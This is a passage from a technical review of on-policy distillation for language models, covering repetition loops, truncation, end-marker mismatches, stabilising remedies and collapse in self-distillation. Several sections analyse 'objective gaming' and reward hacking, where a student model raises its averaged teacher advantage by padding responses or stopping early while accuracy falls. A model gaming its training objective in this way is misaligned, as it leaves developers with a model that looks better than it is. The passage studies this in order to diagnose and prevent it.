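where $\rho$ is the share of tokens in repetitive endings. While $\rho$ is tiny, the loops hardly affect training. As it grows, more of each update comes from text in which the teacher favours more repetition, so the next batch contains longer loops and $\rho$ grows again. This feedback could explain why the change was so abrupt.

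The gradients become biased because the batch no longer contains a reasonable mixture of prefixes, even though the gradient at each prefix may be correct. Truncated rollouts often lack a final answer and never end properly, so the student gets fewer examples of finishing a solution.

The measured advantages also suggest that long, repetitive text improves the objective. Around the jump, both models gave the student's text higher probability, but the teacher's log-probability rose more than the student's. Repetitive tokens had larger advantages throughout training. After the collapse, they made up about 30% of all tokens, and Luo and colleagues report that their average advantage was four to nine times that of other tokens.

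That multiple is hard to take literally. The repetitive group's average can be several times larger only if both averages are positive, but the average over everything the student samples is the negative of the reverse KL, which cannot be above zero. Both averages could still be positive if sampling left out improbable tokens or if some tokens were in neither group. The direction of the difference is better evidence than its size. A run that excluded repetitive tokens from the loss would test the feedback explanation more directly.

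### Restraining the student and adding complete solutions

StableOPD, the remedy that Luo and colleagues propose, adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gold}} + \beta\,\overline{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The first is ordinary supervised training on a complete, correct solution to each problem in the batch, so every update includes some correctly reasoned text that comes to an end, whatever the student has written. The second penalises the student for moving away from a reference model. The suggested reference model is the student as it was at the start of distillation.

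The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Both forms of distillation use OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers.

| Average accuracy (%) | 1.5B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| Supervised training only | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| GRPO | 30.1 | 45.5 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 28.9 | 43.8 |
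| StableOPD | 36.1 | 47.6 |

Standard distillation did slightly worse than supervised training alone, even though its students had already had supervised training. The extra solutions, rather than greater stability, could explain some of StableOPD's advantage but not all of it, because the supervised run used all 46,000 solutions from the same collection and still finished well behind.

A further comparison used the other teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, with the smaller student. Accuracy was 28.0% with standard distillation, 29.7% with the reference penalty, and 35.7% with both the penalty and complete solutions. Most of the gain came when the complete solutions were added, although Luo and colleagues list no result for the solutions without the penalty. Truncation and repetition still increased gradually near the end of the StableOPD run with this teacher, but much later and less severely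 than in the standard run.

The reference penalty has the same weakness as teacher-mixed sampling. It applies at prefixes the student has written, and if a prefix already contains a loop, the original student may well continue it too. In that case the penalty there will be close to zero. The penalty can still prevent the earlier drift that makes loops more common.

### Padding and early stopping

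*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports runs in which the averaged token advantage rose while accuracy fell. The students were versions of Qwen3-1.7B, and the teachers were Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. In one run the responses grew until they hit the length limit, and in another they shrank late in training to little more than an opening phrase.

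In the padding case, suppose the first $n$ tokens contain all the reasoning and their advantages add up to $S$. If the student then adds $m$ tokens of filler with an average advantage of $f$, the average over the whole response is

$$\bar A = \frac{S + m f}{n + m}.$$

A wrong solution with a total score of −50 over 100 tokens averages −0.5 per token. If the student adds 900 tokens on which it and the teacher agree, the total stays at −50 but the average becomes −0.05. The average is now ten times closer to zero, although the solution still contains the same mistakes.

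Wang and colleagues describe this as an incentive to write longer responses. The averaged score does create that incentive, but the usual token-by-token update does not reward neutral filler for diluting the earlier mistakes. Dilution directly weakens the correction. If the loss divides each rollout by its own length, the update against every mistake in the padded solution is ten times smaller. If it divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, padding in one rollout weakens the updates for all of them. The student can then keep making the same mistakes, while the feedback inside loops makes the filler longer.

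A student can also do the opposite and raise its average score per token by ending its response early. It may score well on a standard opening such as "We are given the problem" and worse on the reasoning that follows. Suppose the 20 tokens of the opening total −0.4 and the next 480 tokens total −144. Stopping after the opening would raise the average from −0.29 to −0.02.

This calculation leaves out the end marker, which is also a token the teacher can score. If the teacher assigned a very low probability to the solution ending there, giving the marker an advantage of −20, the short response would average −0.97 and stopping early would no longer improve the objective. Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on how the teacher and the software treat the marker, which also complicates explanations of the long runs.

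The two runs meet the first two tests for objective gaming, because the averaged advantage improved as accuracy worsened. For the third test, the best evidence on long text is still the controlled repetition in *Mismatch Matters*, which lowered the divergence without changing either model.

### Whether the advantage favours correct answers

Wang and colleagues propose a simple check on the teacher's signal, which they call informativeness:

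$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar A \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar A \mid \text{incorrect}\big].$$

Here $\bar A$ is a rollout's average token advantage. If correct rollouts average −0.10 and incorrect ones −0.05, informativeness is −0.05, and the teacher scores incorrect rollouts higher on average. Computing informativeness requires a way to check answers, which is easy in mathematics but harder for open-ended writing.

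Informativeness varied across four teachers distilled into the same base student. With the ordinary 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as teachers, it stayed near zero, and the student improved quickly before levelling off. With the GRPO-trained 4B model, the strongest of the four, it stayed negative and the student did worst. With the GRPO-trained 1.7B model, it started negative but rose above zero, and the student finished best.

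Informativeness can help spot a misleading signal, but it does not identify the cause. A long loop that never reaches an answer counts as an incorrect rollout with an average advantage near zero. Enough of these loops would lower informativeness even if the teacher judged ordinary reasoning well, so a negative value could be an effect of collapse as well as a cause.

To stop extreme advantages from dominating training, Wang and colleagues tried two changes. Clipping replaces any advantage outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Log-scale compression replaces $A$ with

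$$\operatorname{sign}(A)\,\log(1+|A|).$$

Clipping with a lower limit of −2 turns advantages of −3 and −20 into −2. Log-scale compression turns them into about −1.4 and −3.0, so the worse token still gets the larger penalty. Small advantages hardly change under either method.

| Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | GRPO-trained 1.7B teacher | GRPO-trained 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 28.1 | 26.7 |
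| Clipping | 28.6 | 28.1 |
| Log-scale compression | 30.4 | 26.8 |

Log-scale compression worked better with the smaller teacher, and clipping worked better with the larger one. Wang and colleagues suggest that extreme scores from a teacher closely matched to the student still help identify the worst tokens, while those from a distant teacher are mostly noise. The training curves for the 4B teacher also show shorter responses with clipping than without it.

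The gains are modest, and some of the results seem inconsistent. According to the text, the student of the GRPO-trained 4B teacher stays near 2% on AIME 2025 with clipping, but the results table lists 13.5% for the same combination. Standard distillation from the 1.7B teacher averages 28.1%, although the same teacher and student are also the example of collapse into very short answers. That score presumably comes from an earlier checkpoint or another run.

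Both methods make the extreme penalties smaller, which should reduce sudden large updates and may keep the student away from the unusual prefixes where loops begin. Neither directly removes the averaging that lets filler dilute a penalty.

### The same problem in larger models

Larger students are affected too. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) distilled SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model for mathematical proofs, into several students, including two with 30 and 35 billion parameters. SU-01 can reason for more than 100,000 tokens on a hard problem, but these two students' training rollouts stopped at 32,000.

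With direct distillation, the 30-billion-parameter student, Intern-S2-Preview, improved modestly on its tests while its response length, truncation rate and repetition rate all rose. The larger student, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, got noticeably worse, and its truncation rate stayed high. In one printed example, a model reached the correct answer and then repeated the same self-check 972 times, which a test of only the final answer might not reveal.

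The students often failed to end their responses, so He and colleagues first masked the advantages of the markers that end the reasoning and the final answer. This kept the teacher's signal from directly lowering the probability of those markers. Masking helped for a while, but truncation still rose sharply later in training, so the teacher's signal at the end markers was not the only cause.

They then tried a reference penalty like the one in StableOPD, with a weight of 0.5. Truncation fell almost to zero. SimpleOPD, the final method, combines masking with the penalty. These are the results for Intern-S2-Preview:

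| Accuracy (%) | ProofBench | AnswerBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 21.7 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| End-marker masking | 38.1 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| Reference penalty | 38.5 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
| Both | 44.5 | 80.1 | 95.0 |

The masked run looks almost as good in the table as the one with the penalty, although it later became unstable. He et al. selected the best checkpoint from each run, so the table shows how good each student became before any deterioration. The training curves show more clearly which method was safe to continue.

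The penalty's weight needs some tuning, because a weak penalty allows more drift and a strong one limits how much the student can learn from the teacher. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the student, weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2 gave ProofBench scores of 37.2%, 39.7% and 38.0%, compared with 30.8% before distillation.

It is unclear why the reference penalty had such a large effect in SimpleOPD but added only 1.7 points on its own in StableOPD. The students in SimpleOPD were larger and already good at reasoning, so staying near their starting point held them back less. Luo and colleagues' 1.5B student had a truncation rate of about 50% even in the stable phase, and a penalty for moving away from its starting point would not fix that.

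### Choosing which text and tokens to train on

Developers can also change how the student samples its text. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* used top-p sampling, which at each step samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, here 90%. This makes it less likely that one strange token will lead into text where the teacher's guidance is poor. The method also replaced the sampled-token loss with a renormalised reverse KL on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens.

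On AIME 2024, the new loss helped only when combined with top-p sampling. Standard distillation scored 20.4%, the new loss alone 17.7%, top-p sampling alone 21.6%, and the two together 23.6%. Across five mathematics tests, the combination averaged 41.7%, against 36.4% for standard distillation, and produced shorter responses. But masking the special tokens that the two models handle differently raised standard distillation's average to 40.7%, so much of its original deficit on these tests had little to do with the choice of loss.

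*Mismatch Matters* selects which tokens to train on instead, and its results suggest that agreement between the models is a poor guide to where the student can learn. Its hardest setting was distilling Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In standard training, the share of repetitive rollouts on a fixed set of problems rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and average accuracy began and ended at 6.9%. Accuracy rose to 7.2% with training on only the 60% of positions where the models agreed most, and to 14.6% with training on only the 20% where they disagreed most.

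Selecting the disagreements improved accuracy but also increased the average response from 22,400 tokens to 29,700. The full method, TIDE, also limits the penalty for tokens the teacher rejects and trains the student directly on the teacher's most probable tokens where the student gives them little probability. Accuracy rose to 20.3% and the average response fell to 7,300 tokens. In the same comparison, AOPD reached 18.3% with responses of 5,900 tokens. Both methods show the student good alternatives that it would rarely sample.

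Jiang and colleagues argue that even good alternatives from the teacher have limited value on a bad rollout. At one prefix the teacher may give a high probability to "Wait", the start of a correction. But the next prefix contains the token the student wrote instead, so the teacher can only propose "Wait" again and never generates the rest of the correction. Their method has the teacher rewrite the whole rollout before distillation. They developed it for mistaken reasoning, but a rewrite could also remove a loop, provided the teacher detects the loop when asked to revise the text and doesn't merely continue it.

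A simpler way to break the feedback is to keep the text fixed. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) samples rollouts once from the initial student and reuses them, and finds that this is often better than generating new ones. Loops in the original rollouts remain in the data, but their share cannot grow as the student changes. However, the student gets no practice on mistakes it acquires later, and such practice was one reason for training on its own text.

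*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* classifies the runs of Luo and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues as the same kind of feedback failure. This fits how loops grow once they are common, but leaves open what starts them. A mismatch in end markers or a teacher that scores long answers higher could also start them.

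## Competing explanations of the repetitive runs

Two explanations of what starts the loops are based on collapses in almost the same pair of Qwen3 models. According to one, the teacher gives its best scores to bad student text that the teacher itself would rarely generate. According to the other, the teacher and student end their responses with different special tokens, so training penalises the student for stopping.

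### The teacher as an implicit reward model

The first explanation comes from *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, by Cui, Yan and colleagues. Apart from its entropy term, the reverse KL rewards the student for writing text that the teacher gives high probability. Even if a model writes good solutions, its probabilities may be a poor measure of the quality of another model's text.

Cui and colleagues compared a student-teacher pair that worked with one that collapsed. In the working pair, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. In the collapsing pair, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that this second pair failed. Each student trained for 100 rounds of 256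 rollouts with a sampled-token loss.

The loss and the average advantage levelled off equally smoothly in both runs, so nothing in the shape of the curves gave the collapse away. The text was another matter. These are the results on three years of AIME problems, where the software cut off responses at 16,384 tokens for the working pair and 8,192 for the collapsing one:

| | Accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) | Truncated (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
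|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working pair: teacher | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Student before | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Student after | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Collapsing pair: teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The collapsed student almost never finished a response, yet it solved more problems than before training. At least 61% of its responses reached the length limit without being classed as severely repetitive, so exact loops again account for only some of the unfinished responses.

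In both pairs, the trained student wrote text that the initial student would also have found probable. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation mostly changes how often a student does things it already does. They found the same in successful training, where they added a second teacher, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Among problems that the initial student could sometimes solve, the success rate rose for 91% with JustRL and 84% with DeepScaleR. The trained students' lead shrank with more attempts per problem and was gone by 256 attempts, when no problem remained that only a trained student could solve.

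That last result comes from a deliberately one-sided check. Whenever a trained student seemed to have solved a problem the initial student had missed, the initial student got up to 1,024 attempts at it, and the researchers discarded trained students' solutions that relied on invalid reasoning. The trained students got no extra attempts at the problems they had missed. The check is good evidence that these runs added little new ability, but it exaggerates how much coverage the students lost.

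### Ranking responses before training

If the teacher's scores are at fault, the problem should be visible before the student has changed. Cui and colleagues sampled responses from each initial student, ranked them by average token advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. In the working pair, the higher groups contained more correct answers, and their responses were shorter and closer to the teacher's usual length. In the collapsing pair, accuracy was close to zero in the highest groups, and length, truncation and repetition increased with average advantage.

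One student response consisted almost entirely of "T 10", repeated 2,043 times. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, did not repeat itself severely in its own test responses, but it gave this one a better average score than at least 90% of the student's other attempts. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B as teachers.

A second measurement tested whether training followed the ranking. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a response is high when a model finds the response improbable. Cui and colleagues kept the initial responses fixed, measured how much each one's NLL changed during training, and computed a selection gap,

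$$\Gamma = \overline{\Delta \mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{lowest-ranked } 10\%} - \overline{\Delta \mathrm{NLL}}_{\text{highest-ranked } 10\%}.$$

If NLL rises by 3 for the lowest-ranked responses and by 1 for the highest-ranked, the gap is 2, and training has moved the student towards text that the teacher scored well. The gap reached 0.07 in the working pair and about 26 in the collapsing pair. The collapsing student had therefore learned a great deal from its teacher's scores, so random drift is unlikely to explain its behaviour.

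The weak point is the inference from ranking to training, because the ranking averages over whole responses, whereas the update scores each token separately. Cui and colleagues point out that when most advantages are negative, training mainly lowers token probabilities, and well-scored tokens lose the least. That would favour loops relative to other text, but the effect would still have to reach the prefixes where loops begin.

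### Removing the bad responses

Two interventions kept the same teacher and loss but changed the text the student trained on. The first masked the loss on responses that reached the length limit. That run initially resembled the original, then recovered, while the original stayed collapsed. The second started from a student that had already had supervised training, and that run never collapsed.

Average accuracy on AIME and AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, was 1.44% before distillation, 10.16% after the standard run, 13.24% with masking and 16.38% with the warmed-up student. Masking also raised accuracy by 2.58 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, but by only 0.51 points with the 8-billion-parameter one.

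The masking result fits the reward explanation well, since the student recovered once its worst text stopped contributing to the update. But masking was a drastic change that left only about a tenth of the responses in the loss. An appendix describes the masked responses as "truncated or failed", so the mask may also have removed text that was bad in other ways. The warm-up result is harder to interpret because the student started out more accurate and because of the data it had trained on.

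### When stopping counts as a mistake

A model stops by producing a special token. Base models trained on raw documents usually learn a document-end marker, while models trained for conversation learn a turn-end marker. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that this difference can make distillation teach a student never to stop.

Suppose the student has finished its answer and gives its document-end marker a probability of 80%. The teacher would also most likely stop, but it gives 90% to the turn-end marker and 0.001% to the document-end marker. The student's marker therefore gets an advantage of −11.3. If the loss treated the two markers as a single action, the advantage would be +0.12. Clipping, which Wang and colleagues used against padding, would also shrink the negative advantage.

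The student could avoid the penalty by switching to the teacher's turn-end marker, but it almost never samples it. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, and near the end of a response the student gave that marker a probability of about $10^{-11}$. Their runs had 12,800 rollouts of at most 7,168 tokens, so even if the marker had that probability at every position, the student would be expected to sample it about 0.001 times in the whole run. The probability of the student's own marker at the end of rollouts fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

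Many of the responses were correct before they became repetitive. In one, the student reached the right answer after 1,094 tokens, then generated another 7,098, mostly by repeating its "Final Answer" block 704 times.

A full-vocabulary reverse KL would remove the need to sample the marker, but its gradient would still be proportional to the marker's tiny probability. Yang and colleagues did not test this loss. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar one, a reverse KL over 16 tokens, using the same student and Qwen3-8B. The share of training rollouts that reached the limit rose from 14% to 100%. Truncated losses have other faults, so we can't infer from this run how a full-vocabulary loss would behave.

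### Tests of the end-marker explanation

Yang and colleagues first made the software accept either marker as a stop signal. This changed almost nothing, as one would expect if the student never produces the second marker. They then tried three changes to the probabilities:

- moving the teacher's probability for both markers onto the student's marker;
- adding up the two markers' probabilities in each model and training on the total;
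- moving the teacher's probability as in the first change, and also preventing the student from sampling any other end marker.

All three changes kept response length and truncation much closer to the teacher's, and the student's probability of stopping no longer collapsed. The second change also reduced length and truncation for Llama and Gemma models, though Llama's responses remained much longer than the teacher's. Both Gemma models officially recognise the same two markers but had learned to prefer different ones, so comparing their configuration files would not have revealed the problem.

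After 200 steps of ordinary distillation from Qwen3-8B, 95% of rollouts reached the length limit. Zhang and colleagues cut this to 25% by aligning the two end markers. A control that left the markers mismatched, but ignored the gradient wherever the student had sampled an end marker, also cut it to 25%. Average response length on test problems fell from 7,234 tokens to 3,939 with aligned markers and 3,761 in the control. The control is more useful for identifying the cause, because it only removes the penalty for ending a response and gives the student no information about when to stop.

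Zhang and colleagues tested whether any large, persistent penalty would have done the same damage. They started from the aligned setting and gave one ordinary token a teacher log-probability of −10 whenever the student sampled it. They did this separately for five tokens, including a blank line and the word "So". Each time, the student simply stopped using the token, and accuracy fell slightly. The blank line's share of the text, for example, fell from 1.8% to 0.02%.

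Zhang and colleagues conclude that a mismatch is dangerous when the teacher strongly favors a token that the student can't produce and the response needs. A student can rephrase to avoid "So", but it has no substitute for an end marker. However, the injected penalty was milder than the real one. With the same student and JustRL as the teacher, they measured an advantage of −22.5 for one end marker. In that batch, the marker influenced the student's other predictions more than any other token they examined, but in an earlier batch it ranked fourth.

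They propose using forward KL only where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens, and the usual update elsewhere. This raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy from 15.8% to 18.1%, and students with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained 2.5 and 1.7 points. Forward KL can teach a missing end marker directly, so part of the gain may come from that one token. When Zhang and colleagues only aligned the markers, the smallest student reached 18.5%. If the two accuracy figures are comparable, aligning the markers would be enough to produce the whole gain for that student.

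Another of their comparisons supports the same explanation. The method from *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* uses forward KL where the teacher is uncertain, so it doesn't help when the teacher assigns high probability to its own end marker. A 4-billion-parameter student trained with this method stopped finishing its responses, as it did with standard distillation.

### Whether the first study controlled for end markers

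Cui and colleagues observed the collapse in the same pair of models in which Yang and colleagues measured the mismatch, and both groups ran the teacher with its long reasoning mode switched off. The mismatch was therefore almost certainly present in Cui and colleagues' experiments too. Cui and colleagues do not discuss end markers, and none of their experiments aligns the two markers or removes the penalty.

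The comparison between pairs has the same gap. JustRL is derived from its student, so the working pair very probably shared an end marker as well as a way of reasoning. The other two teachers that favoured bad text, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, are also conversational models paired with a base student.

The warm-up doesn't show which explanation is right either. According to the code repository for *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the warmed-up student had trained on answers written by Qwen3-4B, the model that later served as its teacher. Supervised training on those answers gave the student better text to start from, but probably also taught it the teacher's end marker.

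Yang and colleagues distilled the finished version of K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, into its own earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints that had already learned to use the teacher's marker kept stopping normally through 200 steps of ordinary distillation, and aligning the markers made little difference to them.

### How the two explanations fit together

For this pair, the evidence better supports the end-marker explanation of what starts the collapse. Yang and colleagues changed only how the training treats stopping, and the runaway growth disappeared. Their runs used different problems from Cui and colleagues' runs and a tenth of the learning rate, so the result may not carry over exactly. But the reward explanation doesn't predict that changing the treatment of one token per response would be enough to prevent the growth.

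The ranking needs a separate explanation, because Cui and colleagues made it before any training. The mismatch could distort it slightly, since a response that stops incurs the penalty and a truncated one doesn't. With an advantage of −22.5 for the end marker, a 500-token answer would lose 0.045 from its average. That might lower the rank of some short answers, but it doesn't explain why a teacher would score thousands of repetitions of "T 10" so well. Another top-ranked response repeated a nonsense string 2,155 times and then ended by itself, so a response could rank high without avoiding the end marker.

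The end-marker explanation does not fit easily with the masked run. The responses that the mask keeps are mostly ones that ended by themselves. If they ended with the student's own marker, every one of them would have trained the student not to stop, and the masked run should have collapsed sooner. The student may instead have begun to use the teacher's marker, which the mask would then have favoured. Tracking the probabilities of both markers during a masked run would show which of these happened.

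The two explanations can also work together. The mismatch explains why a finished answer doesn't end, but not what the student writes afterwards. Just after the answer, the teacher gives most of its probability to its own end marker, so ordinary text also gets a negative advantage on average. In an established loop, that penalty almost vanishes. Zhang and colleagues found that their teacher rarely looped when it started from the problem, but looped more often when continuing a student's response from around the first repeated paragraph. The mismatch would then prevent the response from ending normally, and the teacher's scores would make a loop the least penalised way to continue.

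### Collapses that alignment does not prevent

Yang and colleagues themselves found a collapse that end markers can't explain. The earliest K2-Horizon checkpoint was more likely to produce a different end marker from its teacher's, but it gave the teacher's marker enough probability to sample it, and ordinary distillation taught it to switch. Later in the 400-step run, the probabilities of both markers fell towards zero and almost every rollout reached the length limit. The same collapse happened more gradually when the loss treated the markers as one action.

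They suggest that the usual update may contribute because it ignores later text. If a student continues instead of stopping, it will go on to disagree with the teacher at later prefixes. An update that followed the reverse KL over whole responses would count that future disagreement against continuing. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with such an update, the usual one lacks an upward push on the end marker's logit of

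$$p_S(\text{stop})\,C \ge 0,$$

where $C$ is the expected total divergence over the rest of the response. If the student stops with probability 0.5 and $C$ is 2, the missing push is 1. The result doesn't mean that the usual update always discourages stopping, only that it encourages it less. The gap also shrinks as the student approaches its teacher, so it fits growth early in training better than a collapse hundreds of steps later.

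Other runs suggest further causes. Yang and colleagues note that Luo and colleagues saw length and repetition surge in models without the same difference in declared end markers. In SimpleOPD, masking the advantages of the end markers only delayed the rise in truncation. A mismatch is easy to check for and should be checked first, but aligned markers don't guarantee a stable run.

### Whether either explanation makes it objective gaming

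Cui and colleagues call their collapse reward hacking. It meets the first test for objective gaming, because the objective improved. The second test is whether the intended capability got worse. By accuracy it didn't, since the student rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. But their grader checks the last boxed answer, so a student that solves a problem and then repeats itself until the length limit can still get credit. If finishing a response is part of the intended capability, the student clearly got worse. The masked run shows that the collapse also lowered its accuracy somewhat, though the student still finished above its starting point.

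For the third test, which asks whether the objective itself favours the bad behaviour, the ranking is good evidence. It compares different texts under the same two models, and the repetitive ones score better. The end-marker explanation gives a more complicated answer. In the earlier example, suppose the teacher gives the remaining 10% to ordinary tokens and the student gives them 20%, in the same proportions. The reverse KL just after the finished answer is then:

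| Student's behaviour | Markers kept separate | Markers treated as one action |
|---|---|---|
| Usually stops, with its own marker | 9.2 | 0.04 |
| Never stops | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Matches the teacher, including its marker | 0 | 0 |

When the loss treats the teacher's and student's stop markers as different actions, a student that never stops has a much lower loss than one that stops with its own marker. The lowest loss, however, belongs to a student that stops as often as the teacher. Training doesn't reach that solution because the gradient towards the teacher's marker is almost zero. The collapse therefore results from both a badly specified objective and a failure of optimisation, and treating the two markers as one action fixes both problems.

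The late K2-Horizon collapse is a better candidate for objective gaming because it still occurs with that correction applied, but the evidence is thin. Accuracy was broadly similar in the corrected and uncorrected runs. Yang and colleagues also did not rank the student's responses by advantage, so it is unknown whether the teacher's scores favoured text that never ends.

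## When the teacher is a copy of the student

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information, such as a worked solution to the problem. Developers don't need a larger model, but much of the teacher's certainty may come from the extra information rather than greater skill. If the teacher's weights also follow the student's, both models can grow more certain until their predictions almost match, without either solving problems any better.

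*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews the field that grew out of two methods from early 2026. Both keep the usual on-policy loop, in which the student writes a rollout, the teacher scores it and an update moves the student towards the teacher, but the teacher also reads extra information before scoring. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the teacher sees a reference solution and its weights stay frozen. In self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher sees either feedback, such as the error message from failed code, or another of the student's answers that turned out to be correct, and its weights move towards the student's after the update.

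Suppose that two ways of continuing a solution are equally good, and the student gives them 70% and 30%. The teacher's extra information happens to double the odds of the first, so the teacher gives it 82%, and the student learns to match this. If the updated student then becomes the teacher, the same information raises the first continuation to 90%, and to 95% a round later. The loss, which is the reverse KL between student and teacher, falls from 0.045 at the start to about 0.00008 after ten rounds, but neither model has learned anything about the problem. With a frozen teacher, the student would have stopped at 82%.

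### The same loop in image models

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) had to solve this problem for DINO, the method for training image models without labels that they introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO takes several crops of an image and trains the student to predict from one crop what the teacher outputs for another. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. Both models output probabilities over categories that have no preset meaning. The two can agree most easily by giving the same output for every image.

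The loss is a cross-entropy, the sum of the teacher's entropy and the forward KL. Both terms can change because DINO's teacher changes during training. Caron and colleagues treat a KL of zero as a sign of collapse, because it indicates a constant output. The kind of collapse can then be identified from the teacher's entropy, which is near zero if the same category always dominates and at its maximum if all categories are always equally likely.

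DINO prevents both with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running average of past outputs, so no category can dominate for every image, but on its own it pushes the output towards uniform probabilities. Sharpening counters this by using a low temperature, which concentrates the probability on fewer categories. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes the test of each adjustment alone. Entropy became very low with only sharpening and very high with only centring, and the KL was close to zero in both cases. In a later experiment, *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) also found that DINO collapses without centring.

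Results also depended on how the teacher was updated. Training failed to converge when the teacher was a direct copy of the latest student, but worked surprisingly well when the teacher stayed frozen for a whole pass through the data. A teacher that was a moving average of past students worked best. Throughout training, this teacher outperformed the student learning from it, probably because averaging many versions of a model acts like combining their predictions.

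DINO's interpretation of the KL also applies to language models. When the teacher changes during training, a low KL may mean only that both models now put nearly all their probability on the same token at each step. The parallel is imperfect, because a language model that has collapsed in this way can still respond differently to different prompts, and self-distillation of language models normally has no centring step.

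### Which settings collapse

Zucchet and Linderman tested these choices on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open language model, using multiple-choice chemistry questions and the SDPO setup. By default, the loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, an even mixture of forward and reverse KL. At each step, the teacher's weights were set to 95% of their previous values plus 5% of the student's. The loss covered the student's 100 most probable tokens, with a tail bucket for the rest. The researchers then changed one setting at a time.

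Entropy collapsed under pure reverse KL, even with the averaged teacher. It also collapsed under the mixed divergence when the teacher was a live copy of the student. With the mixed divergence and the default average, entropy did not collapse, and the student behaved much as it did with a frozen teacher. Among runs that avoided collapse, the settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

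Shortening the token list raised entropy when the loss had a tail bucket, but made little difference when the software renormalised the listed probabilities instead. A likely reason is that a shorter list puts more tokens in the bucket, so the student learns fewer of the teacher's sharpened preferences.

Each chemistry setting had only one run, but Zucchet and Linderman found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. There they used the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, with three runs per setting. In these runs, settings that lower entropy worked only at small learning rates. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, reverse KL left the student worse than the base model, while mixtures closer to forward KL still improved the student at three times that rate. Training with a live teacher collapsed at learning rates that were safe with a frozen or averaged teacher.

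In the two-continuation example, an averaged teacher that takes 5% of the student's weights at each step would make the drift about twenty times slower but wouldn't stop it. It is therefore a little surprising that entropy levelled off in 500-step runs on GSM8K. Zucchet and Linderman's explanation is that, in the good settings, the divergence and the tail bucket raise entropy enough to balance the fall caused by the extra information. They also point out that reverse KL was not found to work best in the published papers on self-distillation. One of those papers reports using reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL.

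### Losing solutions without losing entropy

A frozen teacher removes the feedback between rounds, but the extra information it sees can still favour some correct answers over others. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies the case where the teacher sees one of the student's own correct answers. Common solutions benefit twice, because they are more likely to be chosen as demonstrations and because a teacher that has seen a demonstration gives higher probability to text resembling it.

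They work out the best possible student for a frozen teacher. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the base model's probability of a whole answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y \mid d)$ for its probability after seeing demonstration $d$. Minimising the reverse KL to the teacher, plus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right).$$

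In reinforcement learning with the same kind of penalty, the exponent contains the reward instead. Two correct answers earn the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model.

Suppose the base model assigns 30% probability to one correct solution and 10% to another, and that seeing either solution doubles its probability and halves the other's. If the demonstrations follow the student's own proportions, three quarters of them show the common solution. With no penalty, the ratio rises from 3:1 to 6:1, although both solutions are correct. The penalty makes the change smaller but doesn't reverse it. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is about 4.2:1.

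To measure the effect, Nicolicioiu and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B find paths through graphs whose nodes were everyday words. Each graph had several chains leading out from the centre, such as one of birds and another of fruits, and more than one reached the target. In training, some routes had 11 nodes and others 15, so a model could do well by learning only the easy ones. The self-distilled model had good accuracy with one attempt, and the best of any method on larger graphs. But extra attempts barely helped it, and across 64 attempts it used fewer kinds of chain than models trained with GRPO. It failed completely on graphs where some routes to the target had a missing link.

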